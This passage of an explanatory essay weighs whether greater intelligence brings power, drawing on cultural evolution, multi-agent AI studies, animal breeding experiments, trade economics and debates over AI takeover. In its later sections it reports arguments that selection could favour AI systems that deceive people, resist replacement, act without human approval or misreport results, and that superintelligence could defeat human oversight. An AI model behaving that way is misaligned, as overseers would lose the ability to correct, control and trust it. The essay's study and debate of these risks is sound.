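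People also disagree about how much time there is to build those limits. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He thinks people might have little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. His estimate is a personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the major effects of AI to take decades. But if he is even roughly right, most of the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would come too late.

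### Whom the idea serves

Other critics ask who benefits from the belief that intelligence brings power. The philosopher Stephen Cave argued in 2017 that people have long used rankings of intelligence to justify ruling others. Aristotle held that some people were natural slaves because they couldn't reason well enough to govern themselves. European colonisers said much the same about the peoples they conquered, as men did about women. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised tens of thousands of people, many of whom officials had labelled feeble-minded, sometimes based on intelligence tests. Cave suspects that this history also helps explain the fear of AI, because people who believe that the cleverest should rule will expect a cleverer machine to rule them.

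Cave's history is a powerful objection to the idea that the more intelligent *should* rule. The competition claim is only that they tend to win, which could be true even if their winning were a disaster. But the history is also some evidence against the competition claim. The colonisers had ships, guns and an organised state behind them, and there is no good reason to think they were more intelligent than the people they conquered. They claimed superior intelligence to justify power they had gained in other ways.

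Other critics are more concerned with today's technology companies. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes superintelligence as a story told by technology leaders who say it is inevitable and that only they can keep everyone safe from it. The writer Cory Doctorow argues in *The ordinariness of evil* (2026) that whenever an AI company's boss warns about the terrible potential of its products, the boss is also boasting about their potential. The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that the word "superhuman" leaves out what matters most about being human.

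Governments have adopted the idea too. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha (2026) uses this remark in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* to show how misleading language shapes policy.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the belief that intelligence equals power drives the race between AI companies. If each company thinks the first to build superintelligence will gain enormous power, none wants to stop while the others continue. The belief could do serious harm even if it were false, because the companies would take risks to gain power that superintelligence couldn't give them. Aguirre does expect superintelligence to be powerful, but he expects it to take power for itself instead of giving it to the company that built it. He mainly disagrees with the companies about who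 would end up in charge.

### Does it matter where a belief comes from?

None of this shows that the belief is false. Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi complain that today's AI debates grew out of the science fiction of the 1990s, especially Vinge's. Butler, Turing and Good had the idea much earlier, but the belief could be true even if it had come from fiction. Robert Goddard, who built the first liquid-fuelled rocket, became interested in spaceflight after reading a novel about invading Martians, and rockets later reached the Moon.

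Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for something. If a chief executive who is raising money says that superintelligence is two years away and gives no reasons, investors should be sceptical. But we don't have to trust Good, because anyone can check the steps of his argument. MIRI's leaders also believe that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but they are unlikely to be advertising it, since they want governments to stop companies from building it.

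Interests can favour the other side too. A company facing new regulation might be glad to hear that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor were turning their essay into a book in 2025, but that doesn't count against their arguments either. Doctorow could likewise be right about the bosses' motives even though he calls AI "mostly a novelty", a description that is hard to reconcile with AI's record in mathematics.

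Believing that intelligence brings power could help make it true. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI's power depends largely on what people let it do. People who think that the most intelligent party is bound to take charge, or deserves to, will be more willing to let a machine make their decisions. The machine could then become very powerful without outwitting anyone.

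## The reply that human power comes from culture and cooperation

Narayanan and Kapoor credit human power to knowledge, tools and technology. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people got these things mostly from each other. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. People copy what earlier generations learned, improve it slightly and pass it on. The result is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and skill beyond what any one person could invent. If this is why humans came to dominate other species, a more intelligent machine might not gain the same kind of power from its intelligence alone.

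Boyd and colleagues illustrate this with the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic, where winter temperatures average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with bone needles that left holes narrower than the thread. They had no good wood for bows, so they used driftwood, horn or antler and lashed a web of sinew to the back for strength.

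People often don't know why such methods work. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe, but a shorter treatment can leave enough cyanide to cause serious harm over the years without changing the taste. A clever cook who skipped a step would notice nothing wrong, so in this case it is safer to copy the whole method than to work out which steps seem necessary.

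### The Franklin expedition

In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the north of Canada. No earlier British polar expedition had been better equipped, and it carried a large library and enough food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the survivors set out on foot. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Inuit had raised children on the island for at least 700 years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". In *Culture*, Boyd asks why Franklin's men couldn't find enough food there.

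The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the local Netsilik Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and then completed the first voyage through the passage.

Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik and about two years to use it, so intelligence without local knowledge evidently wasn't enough. But knowledge wasn't the only difference. Franklin had 129 men to feed, whereas the Netsilik lived in small groups and Amundsen had six companions. Illness, and possibly lead from tinned food, had weakened the sailors. In *Humans’ capacity for culture is the key to our success*, an interview with *Maclean's*, Henrich says that Franklin wouldn't consult the Inuit because he thought they were ignorant savages. If so, prejudice helped to kill the crew, and a commander who was better at learning might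 have saved them. Henrich has collected many similar stories, but because they are stories of failure, they don't show how often clever newcomers cope.

### Apes and toddlers

If people owe their success to learning from others, they should be unusually good at it even before they have had much schooling. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and reaching for something with a stick. The social tasks included copying a solution, understanding a hint about where a reward was and following someone's gaze.

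| Average correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children led only in the social tasks, but they should have led in both kinds if humans simply had more general intelligence. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that bonobos gave similar results.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Humans ran all the tests, so the apes had to read the gestures of another species. The children had also been using language for about a year. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and human adults would easily beat them at physical reasoning. Herrmann and colleagues think adults owe that lead largely to what they learn from their culture, but they didn't follow the children to find out. The lead could also come partly from a brain that takes longer to mature.

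Learning from others is part of intelligence, so intelligence may still have been important. The result suggests that this part may have mattered more than the ability to work things out alone. Henrich goes further. He told the Canadian research organisation CIFAR that "our intelligence alone isn't the whole story," and he thinks it isn't even the most important part.

### The collective brain

Henrich calls a group that shares knowledge a collective brain, and argues that larger and better connected groups invent more and forget less. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland show how a small group can forget. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but couldn't make them. Without these tools, they couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the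 plentiful fish for about forty years. Other Inuit brought the tools in about 1862. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population began to grow.

Henrich's model of this process, published in 2004, assumes that each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners do worse than the master, but a few do as well or better. Suppose each learner has a 5 percent chance of this. The chance that at least one of n learners succeeds is

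1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 40 percent for ten learners and 99.4 percent for a hundred. The small group will probably lose a little skill in each generation, while the large one will probably keep or improve it.

Connections between groups help because they give learners more people to copy, but too many can be harmful. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, describe an experiment in which well-connected people converged on similar solutions and then had fewer different ideas to combine. Models suggest that innovation is fastest when groups are partly connected. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, propose that hunter-gatherers have long lived in such networks, because they move between camps and cooperate with unrelated people.

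In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues tested how group size affects toolmaking. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that they put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a demonstration of how to make a simple arrowhead or a more complex fishing net, then drew tools in a computer game for 15 rounds, seeing teammates' designs and scores after each round. Most students' first tools were worse than the one demonstrated, but the final tools in groups of 8 and 16 were as good or better. Those two group sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of larger groups may taper off.

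The next table shows how many groups had given up the net by the last round. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a person working alone would have an 80 percent chance of drawing only arrowheads by then. The last column shows how many groups would be expected to give up the net if every member had that same chance.

| Group size | Groups | Had lost the net | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
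| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The match is close, so larger groups kept the net mainly because they had more people who might continue making it. In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) even used the same data to argue that larger groups performed worse. Derex found a slight tendency the other way, but it wasn't statistically significant. He replied that, according to the theory, larger groups should do better precisely because more people try. That seems right, but then the experiment gives no good evidence that being in a larger group makes individuals better at the harder task.

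### The dispute over Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that Tasmanian technology then declined slowly until Europeans arrived. Henrich built his model to explain this decline, which he attributed to the islanders losing contact with most of the people they could learn from.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this. They point out that people in small societies usually learn from their parents rather than from the best craftsman. When simulated learners copy only their parents, population size has no effect on skill. The model also treats skill as fixed, although people can compensate for a lost expert by practising more. And a group that gets slightly worse at something needn't switch to a simpler method.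 If an epidemic reduces a village's catch from 100 fish a day to 90, the village may keep its nets, since it has fewer people to feed. Leiden University's summary of the study, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), adds that the Tasmanian record itself conflicts with the model.

Evidence from other societies is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex tools among 40 farming and herding groups, but some studies of other societies found no such link. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) showed that the predicted effect of population depends heavily on how one defines complexity.

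Derex and Mesoudi defend a weaker version of the theory. They say it depends on how many people share information, which is hard to measure when neighbouring groups trade and intermarry. They also say the theory was never meant to explain which tools people need. The defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test.

Vaesen and colleagues' criticism is strong enough that Tasmania shouldn't count as a proven case. But they dispute a theory about group size. Even if they are completely right, people still depend on knowledge no one could have invented alone.

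### Chollet's objection to the lone brain

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, used a similar idea to argue against the intelligence explosion in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He said that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a civilisation as well as a brain. Improving only the brain would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more.

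Chollet doubted that a human brain could even survive in an octopus's body, because it is built to control hands. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. If the brain were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances, but they don't. Since it takes a civilisation to build an AI, he saw no reason to think an AI could build a better one by itself. He later said on the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

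Yudkowsky replied point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepted that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but said this doesn't mean it needs a lot. He suggested that an AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days. He also objected to inferring the limits of intelligence from the cleverest people, since a clever chimpanzee could have used the same argument to conclude that nobody would ever walk on the Moon.

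His best example is the game of Go. Human players build on centuries of recorded games and learn from stronger players. AlphaGo started from human games too, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and passed human level in three days. This shows that a mind can outdo a human tradition without inheriting it. But surviving an Arctic winter is more like Narayanan and Kapoor's example of driving, because writing a realistic simulator to practise in would require already knowing a lot about ice, seals and frostbite.

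Yudkowsky also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. He infers that human brains combine inefficiently. This inference is fair for a game in which a team must agree on each move, but weaker for work that people can divide, such as building an aeroplane. Kasparov had also studied the same chess tradition as his opponents, so the game shows what talent and practice can do when both sides have access to the same culture.

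### Machines that start with human culture

The most serious problem with using Henrich's argument to show that AI will be limited is that AI systems start with a culture. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so a new model is more like Amundsen after the Inuit had taught him than like Franklin. Developers can also copy what an AI system learns, so a population of them wouldn't lose a skill the way the Polar Inuit lost kayak building after an epidemic, as long as someone kept the files.

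If Henrich is right about why humans overtook other apes, his argument supports Bostrom's view that a machine could be extremely powerful if it accumulated knowledge much faster than people do. Culture would then be a means by which intelligence has its effects.

The argument has limits. Much human skill is still unwritten, as it was when the Netsilik taught Amundsen in person, and people can refuse to share what they know. More importantly, people can use the same libraries, so inherited knowledge mostly lets a machine catch up with them. To get ahead, it has to absorb more of that knowledge than people can, add to it or cooperate better. AI systems already know about more subjects than any person does, and they have added to mathematics, but it is less clear how well they cooperate.

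### Do teams of AI agents beat single ones?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of agent team, using nine models from three companies and 260 combinations of model, team and task. Each team had the same tools as a single agent and about the same amount of computing in total, so a single agent could take more steps than each team member. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams' average success rates were than the single agents'.

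| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, for example, the success rate rose from 35 to 63 percent. One agent could read regulatory filings while others searched other sources, and a coordinator combined their findings. In *Minecraft*, a single agent made a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, then spent much of its effort on messages. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. The software and command-line results are less certain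 because each combination attempted only 20 problems.

Most later work casts doubt on the value of teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did as well as teams or better on questions that require combining several facts, when both could use the same amount of text to reason. A summary passed between agents can lose information about the original material but can't add any. Teams should become competitive if a single agent can't make good use of everything it has read, or if the team can use more text. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, 2026) found that extra copies of a model help only if the model is capable enough and the task is suitable. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to use a team to serve customers.

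Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams the number keeps growing as agents join, while in others it reaches a ceiling. A standard statistical formula shows how this can happen. If N agents answer the same question and any two of their errors have correlation r, their average is worth as much as that of

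N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent agents. When r is 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than five. Copying preserves knowledge, but it can also produce the sameness that slowed innovation in Derex and Mesoudi's well-connected groups.

Large teams can still be useful despite these findings. Holding computing constant is a fair way to test whether organisation helps, but it removes the main reason for having a team. Derex's experiment did not give a single student sixteen times as long to think. A company can buy more computing and run many agents at once, as OpenAI did when about 10,000 of them found its Navier–Stokes proof. Searching for a proof also suits a large team, because only one agent has to succeed and a computer can check the result.

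### Single minds or systems of minds?

The competition claim is weak when applied to single minds with unequal access to knowledge. The Netsilik didn't need better brains than Franklin's crew to live where the crew died. The claim is stronger when both sides can draw on the same knowledge, as in Kasparov's game, but few contests outside games meet that condition.

A better-supported claim is that, when two systems of minds have similar resources, the one that learns more, forgets less and coordinates better will usually win. The disputes over Tasmania and the failures of agent teams show that a system's size alone is a poor measure of these abilities.

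On this version, AI could still become powerful, because one capable model can quickly be copied many times and the copies can share what they learn. They would compete with human organisations, many of which would also use AI. A machine with a superhuman brain but no access to human knowledge, tools or help might do no better than Franklin, though nobody is trying to build AI that way.

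## Whether competition favours the more intelligent

More intelligent animals have competed with less intelligent ones under natural selection for more than 500 million years. Success in that competition means leaving more descendants, whether or not the animal is intelligent. Biology can therefore test the claim that competition favours the more intelligent without making it true by definition.

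### What counts as winning

Humans look like the clear winners or like a minor species, depending on what one counts. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that all living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants account for 450 billion tonnes, bacteria for about 70 billion, and humans for 0.06 billion, or roughly a hundredth of one percent. A single species of Antarctic krill contains nearly as much carbon as humans do, and so do the world's termites. The figure for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, but even a tenth of it would be more than a hundred times the human total.

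| Measure of success | Leader | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of carbon | Plants, 450 billion tonnes | 0.06 billion tonnes |
| Number of individual animals | Nematodes, mostly tiny worms | About 8 billion |
| Time on Earth | Bacteria, over 3 billion years | About 300,000 years |
| Deliberate control of other species | Humans | |

Only the last row favours us, but by a wide margin. People helped wipe out about half of all large land mammals between 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the mass of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth of what it was, and that the mass of plants has roughly halved since civilisation began. Humans and their livestock now outweigh all other vertebrates except fish.

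Whether livestock have done well out of contact with a more intelligent species depends on how success is measured. Cattle, pigs and other farm animals together weigh more than humanity, and domestic poultry weigh about three times as much as all wild birds, but these animals have very little control over their own lives.

Kurzweil's claim is about control, so the last row tests it most fairly, and humans pass that test. But humans have not outcompeted bacteria, and the two mostly don't compete for the same things. When they do conflict, bacteria can withstand human attempts to kill them, even without a brain. Some divide about every twenty minutes, and the few that happen to survive an antibiotic can soon replace those it killed.

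### Breeding cleverer flies and fish

Humans and bacteria differ in thousands of ways besides intelligence, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Researchers can get closer to a fair test by breeding animals of one species to learn better and then checking how well they survive.

The biologists Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for their ability to learn. They let flies lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they offered both jellies without quinine and bred from the eggs laid on the fruit that hadn't been bitter, so the next generation came mostly from flies that had remembered. After many generations the flies learned noticeably better. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), they raised larvae from these flies alongside a rival strain, without enough food for all of them. Fewer survived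 than among larvae from ordinary flies. Crossing the separately bred lines made no difference, which rules out inbreeding as the cause. The better ability to learn reduced the larvae's survival even though they had no use for it in that contest.

Other breeding experiments found similar drawbacks. *The quick are the dead* lists several, including flies with better long-term memory that coped worse with drying out. Male worms that were better at learning smells survived less well, although they fathered more offspring. In the paper's own study, pheasants that were slow to reverse something they had learned lived longer in the wild. This is a correlation, so some other trait might explain it.

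The disadvantages of learning quickly aren't always large. In *What are the costs of learning?*, wasps bred to learn quickly lived as long as ordinary wasps and laid as many eggs. Their learning ability declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it, which suggests a small disadvantage. The wasps also lived in comfortable conditions, and the disadvantage may matter much more when food is scarce.

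The most informative experiments used guppies. In *Artificial selection on relative brain size in the guppy reveals costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain* (2013), Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred some lines for large brains and others for small ones. Within two generations, the large-brained lines had brains about 9 percent larger relative to body size. Large-brained females were better at learning to tell different numbers of symbols apart. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, by about 20 percent in males and 8 percent in females, and produced about 19 percent fewer young in their first brood.

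Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, then put fish from the same lines in danger. They built six artificial streams, stocked each with 800 guppies, and after an acclimatisation period added one pike cichlid, a fish that hunts guppies. Thirteen weeks later, the estimated survival rates were:

| | Large-brained | Small-brained |
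|---|---|---|
| Females | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males | 38.3% | 40.0% |

Large-brained females were about 15 percent more likely to survive than small-brained females. The small difference between large-brained and small-brained males could easily be due to chance. Kotrschal and colleagues suspect that larger brains helped the males too, but that large-brained males are also more colourful, so the cichlids could see them more easily.

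A rough calculation combines the two experiments. Suppose that every surviving female has one brood, and that large-brained females have 19 percent fewer young. For every 100 young that an average small-brained female would bear if she were certain to survive, the expected numbers are:

Large-brained: 0.502 × 81 = 40.7

Small-brained: 0.436 × 100 = 43.6

The small-brained females have about 7 percent more young. If the fish had to survive twice as long at the same risk before breeding, squaring the survival rates would give 20.4 young for the large-brained females and 19.0 for the small-brained ones, so the large-brained females would have about 7 percent more. The real figures would depend on later broods and much else, but the same brain size can be an advantage or a disadvantage depending on how dangerous the stream is.

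Other evidence is less consistent. *Predation impacts brain allometry and offspring production in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* notes that predators seem to favour larger brains in some comparisons and smaller ones in others. In one study, only male guppies grew heavier brains when exposed to predators, which is not what the stream experiment would suggest.

### Bigger brains in new places

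If a larger brain mainly helps an animal deal with surprises, it should be most useful in unfamiliar places. People have unintentionally tested this by releasing birds all over the world. *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (Daniel Sol and colleagues, 2005) examined more than 600 such introductions. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, apparently because they were readier to try new foods and ways of feeding. Later work found the same for mammals and reptiles but, as Kotrschal and colleagues point out, not for fish.

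A larger brain also takes longer to grow. Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2016) compared 474 mammal species in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*. Larger-brained mammals had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters, all of which made them more vulnerable to extinction. The researchers found no direct benefit from a larger brain that might offset this. Among primates, larger brains were directly associated with greater risk.

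People cause most of the threats these mammals face, by hunting them or clearing their habitat. An orangutan is far more intelligent than a rat, but the rat does better around humans because it eats almost anything and breeds quickly. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support either side of the argument. Humans, the most intelligent species, are winning, as the competition claim predicts, but among other species a moderate advantage in intelligence gives little protection.

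The evidence suggests that intelligence spreads when its benefits outweigh the energy and time it requires. It tends to help where conditions change or mistakes are deadly, and much less where food is short or fast breeding matters most. Read strictly, then, the claim that a more intelligent process "inherently" outcompetes a less intelligent one is false in biology. The claim still holds if other things are equal, but a bigger brain makes them unequal because it needs more energy and time.

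The experiments are a poor guide to how large an advantage superintelligence would have, because they compared brains that differed by only a few percent, and a machine has no gut to shrink or pregnancy to prolong. But AI also takes resources to run, so companies face the same trade-off as the guppies. A company that needs its invoices sorted will choose a cheap model that is good enough over a more capable one that costs fifty times as much.

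### Trading with a more able partner

In a market, the less able party needn't lose. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. They gain when each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least other output. Economists call this comparative advantage.

Suppose a machine can complete 10 designs or 5 repairs in an hour, while a person can complete 1 design or 2 repairs. The machine is faster at both. But in the time each takes to do one repair, the machine could complete two designs and the person only half a design, so the person has a comparative advantage in repairs.

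A person and a machine each work for ten hours. Without trade, the person spends five hours on designs and five on repairs, while the machine spends eight on designs and two on repairs. If they trade, the person does only repairs, the machine makes only designs, and they swap 10 repairs for 10 designs.

| | Alone | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 designs, 10 repairs | 10 designs, 10 repairs |
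| Machine | 80 designs, 10 repairs | 90 designs, 10 repairs |

The machine and the person both end up with more when they trade, so a person with no absolute advantage still has something to sell. This is true however much better the machine is. If it made a thousand designs an hour, it would gain even more by leaving the repairs to somebody else.

However, the example has only one machine, whose time is limited. Suppose instead that anyone can rent another copy for $10 an hour. The machine's five repairs an hour then cost $2 each, so a person who manages two an hour can't earn more than $4. Repairs are still the person's best option, because designs would bring in only $1 an hour. But if food and housing cost $6 for every hour the person works, the wage doesn't cover them. If the machine's rent falls to $1 an hour, the wage falls to 40 cents. So although comparative advantage guarantees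 that the person has something worth doing, the work may not pay enough to live on.

Horses have already lost out in economic competition. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark notes that the number of working horses in England fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. Horses would still have been worth employing at a low enough wage, but that wage no longer covered the cost of feeding them.

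The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people might avoid this fate if computing power stays scarce. If an hour of machine time can earn $1,000 designing drugs, nobody will use it for repairs unless each repair brings in at least $200. The person in the example could then earn up to $400 an hour. Smith's argument is correct and the exception is important, but it requires demand for machines to keep growing faster than factories can supply them. The machines' owners might also outbid people for the land and electricity that people need to live. Smith recognised this danger for energy and suggested that governments could reserve some for human use.

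Unlike horses, people can also own shares in the machines and vote to tax them. But Ricardo's argument assumes that both sides respect property and the stronger doesn't take what it wants by force. European colonisers, for example, could have gained from trade with almost everyone they conquered. So the less able party's position eventually depends more on who makes and enforces the rules than on what it can sell.

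### Selection without a plan

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could lead to an AI takeover even if no human or machine intended it. Most takeover scenarios instead involve a machine that seeks power. Natural selection requires only variation, a way of passing traits on, and a tendency for some traits to spread faster than others. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on those that did well, and companies adopt the ones that help them compete.

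Some invented figures show how quickly this might work. Suppose one company in ten uses an AI that acts without asking for approval, and the rest use one that waits for permission. The first kind saves money, so its use grows 20 percent faster every three months. The ratio between the two starts at 1 to 9, and after three years it is

(1/9) × 1.2¹² ≈ 0.99.

By then about half the companies use the AI that acts without asking people first, and after six years about 90 percent do. Managers switch because that system is cheaper, and none of them has to decide that people should lose control.

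Hendrycks expects such pressures to favour AI systems that deceive people or resist replacement, if these traits help them spread. Evolution has also produced cooperation, often because animals that help each other do better than those that don't. Hendrycks doubts that cooperation would protect people, since AI systems might gain more by cooperating with each other than with slower, less capable humans.

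The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that the better comparison is domestication. Wolves became dogs because people kept the friendly ones. Developers and customers also choose which AI systems to copy, and they usually prefer obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI would become very dangerous if it "went feral" and started to reproduce without human supervision.

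Domestication is the better description of the AI industry today, because no company knowingly copies a model that works against it. But breeders can select only for what they notice, and a customer may not notice that an AI has misreported its results. Selection would then favour AI that seems obedient, whether or not it is. Competition can also override a breeder's preferences. People have bred bulldogs that struggle to breathe because the breed sells, and a company might accept an AI that is a little harder to control if all its rivals were using one.

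Even if Hendrycks is completely right, his argument supports Kurzweil's conclusion better than it supports Kurzweil's reason for it. Selection favours whatever spreads, and an AI could spread because it is cheap, appealing or hard to switch off, so the AI systems that displaced people might not be the most intelligent ones available.

### When institutions no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose power even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. An employer has to pay workers enough to keep them. A government needs people to pay taxes and serve in its army, so it has a reason to keep them fairly healthy, educated and content. If AI can do the work and the fighting, those reasons disappear.

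Oil states are a partial precedent. A government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' labour or consent, and many such governments are undemocratic. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce each other. Companies that earn most of their money from AI could lobby against limits on it, and AI-written news and entertainment could make voters more comfortable with the change.

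One objection is that people would notice they were losing control. They could still vote, and if their AI systems really served them, they could ask those systems how to keep control. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained one of the most democratic countries in the world, with the state investing the proceeds for the public. But Norway already had strong institutions when it found the oil. Its example suggests that a country can receive enormous wealth without needing much labour and still serve its people, provided it settles who owns the wealth before anyone becomes rich enough to oppose the decision.

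The objection also works better for one country than for the world. Voters could decide to keep people in charge of their factories and armies, then find that a neighbour that hadn't done so was growing twice as fast. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger where people have rivals than where they can still coordinate.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should hand to AI. Citing sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once the figures show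 a machine drives more safely, it makes sense for people to drive less.

Mills linked the view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

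Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he considers it "a terrible idea" to let AI govern, but has mixed views on letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would also accept limits on how independently AI can build the next generation of AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which might make decisions faster but wouldn't be worth the loss of self-government. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

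Executives at Anthropic's rivals presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same words Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports Amodei's complaint that some competitors repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

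None of the executives who spoke publicly proposed that AI should govern. They may still disagree about where a task ends and governing begins. An AI that designs a cancer drug is completing a task. If it also decides which patients a health service will treat, it is doing something governments are normally responsible for, though giving it that decision could look like a small gain in efficiency.

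Democracies already hand important decisions to experts, such as central bankers. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this works because elected politicians can monitor the experts, judge their performance and take the power back. A superintelligence might understand its supervisors far better than they understood it, which would threaten all three of these checks. Rost also uses the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them.

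The comparison with self-driving cars has a weakness. Anyone can count crashes, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer is better. Budgets and foreign policies have no similar measure, because people disagree about what they should achieve. So although a good safety record is a strong reason to let a machine drive, it is a poor reason to let one decide what a government should aim for.

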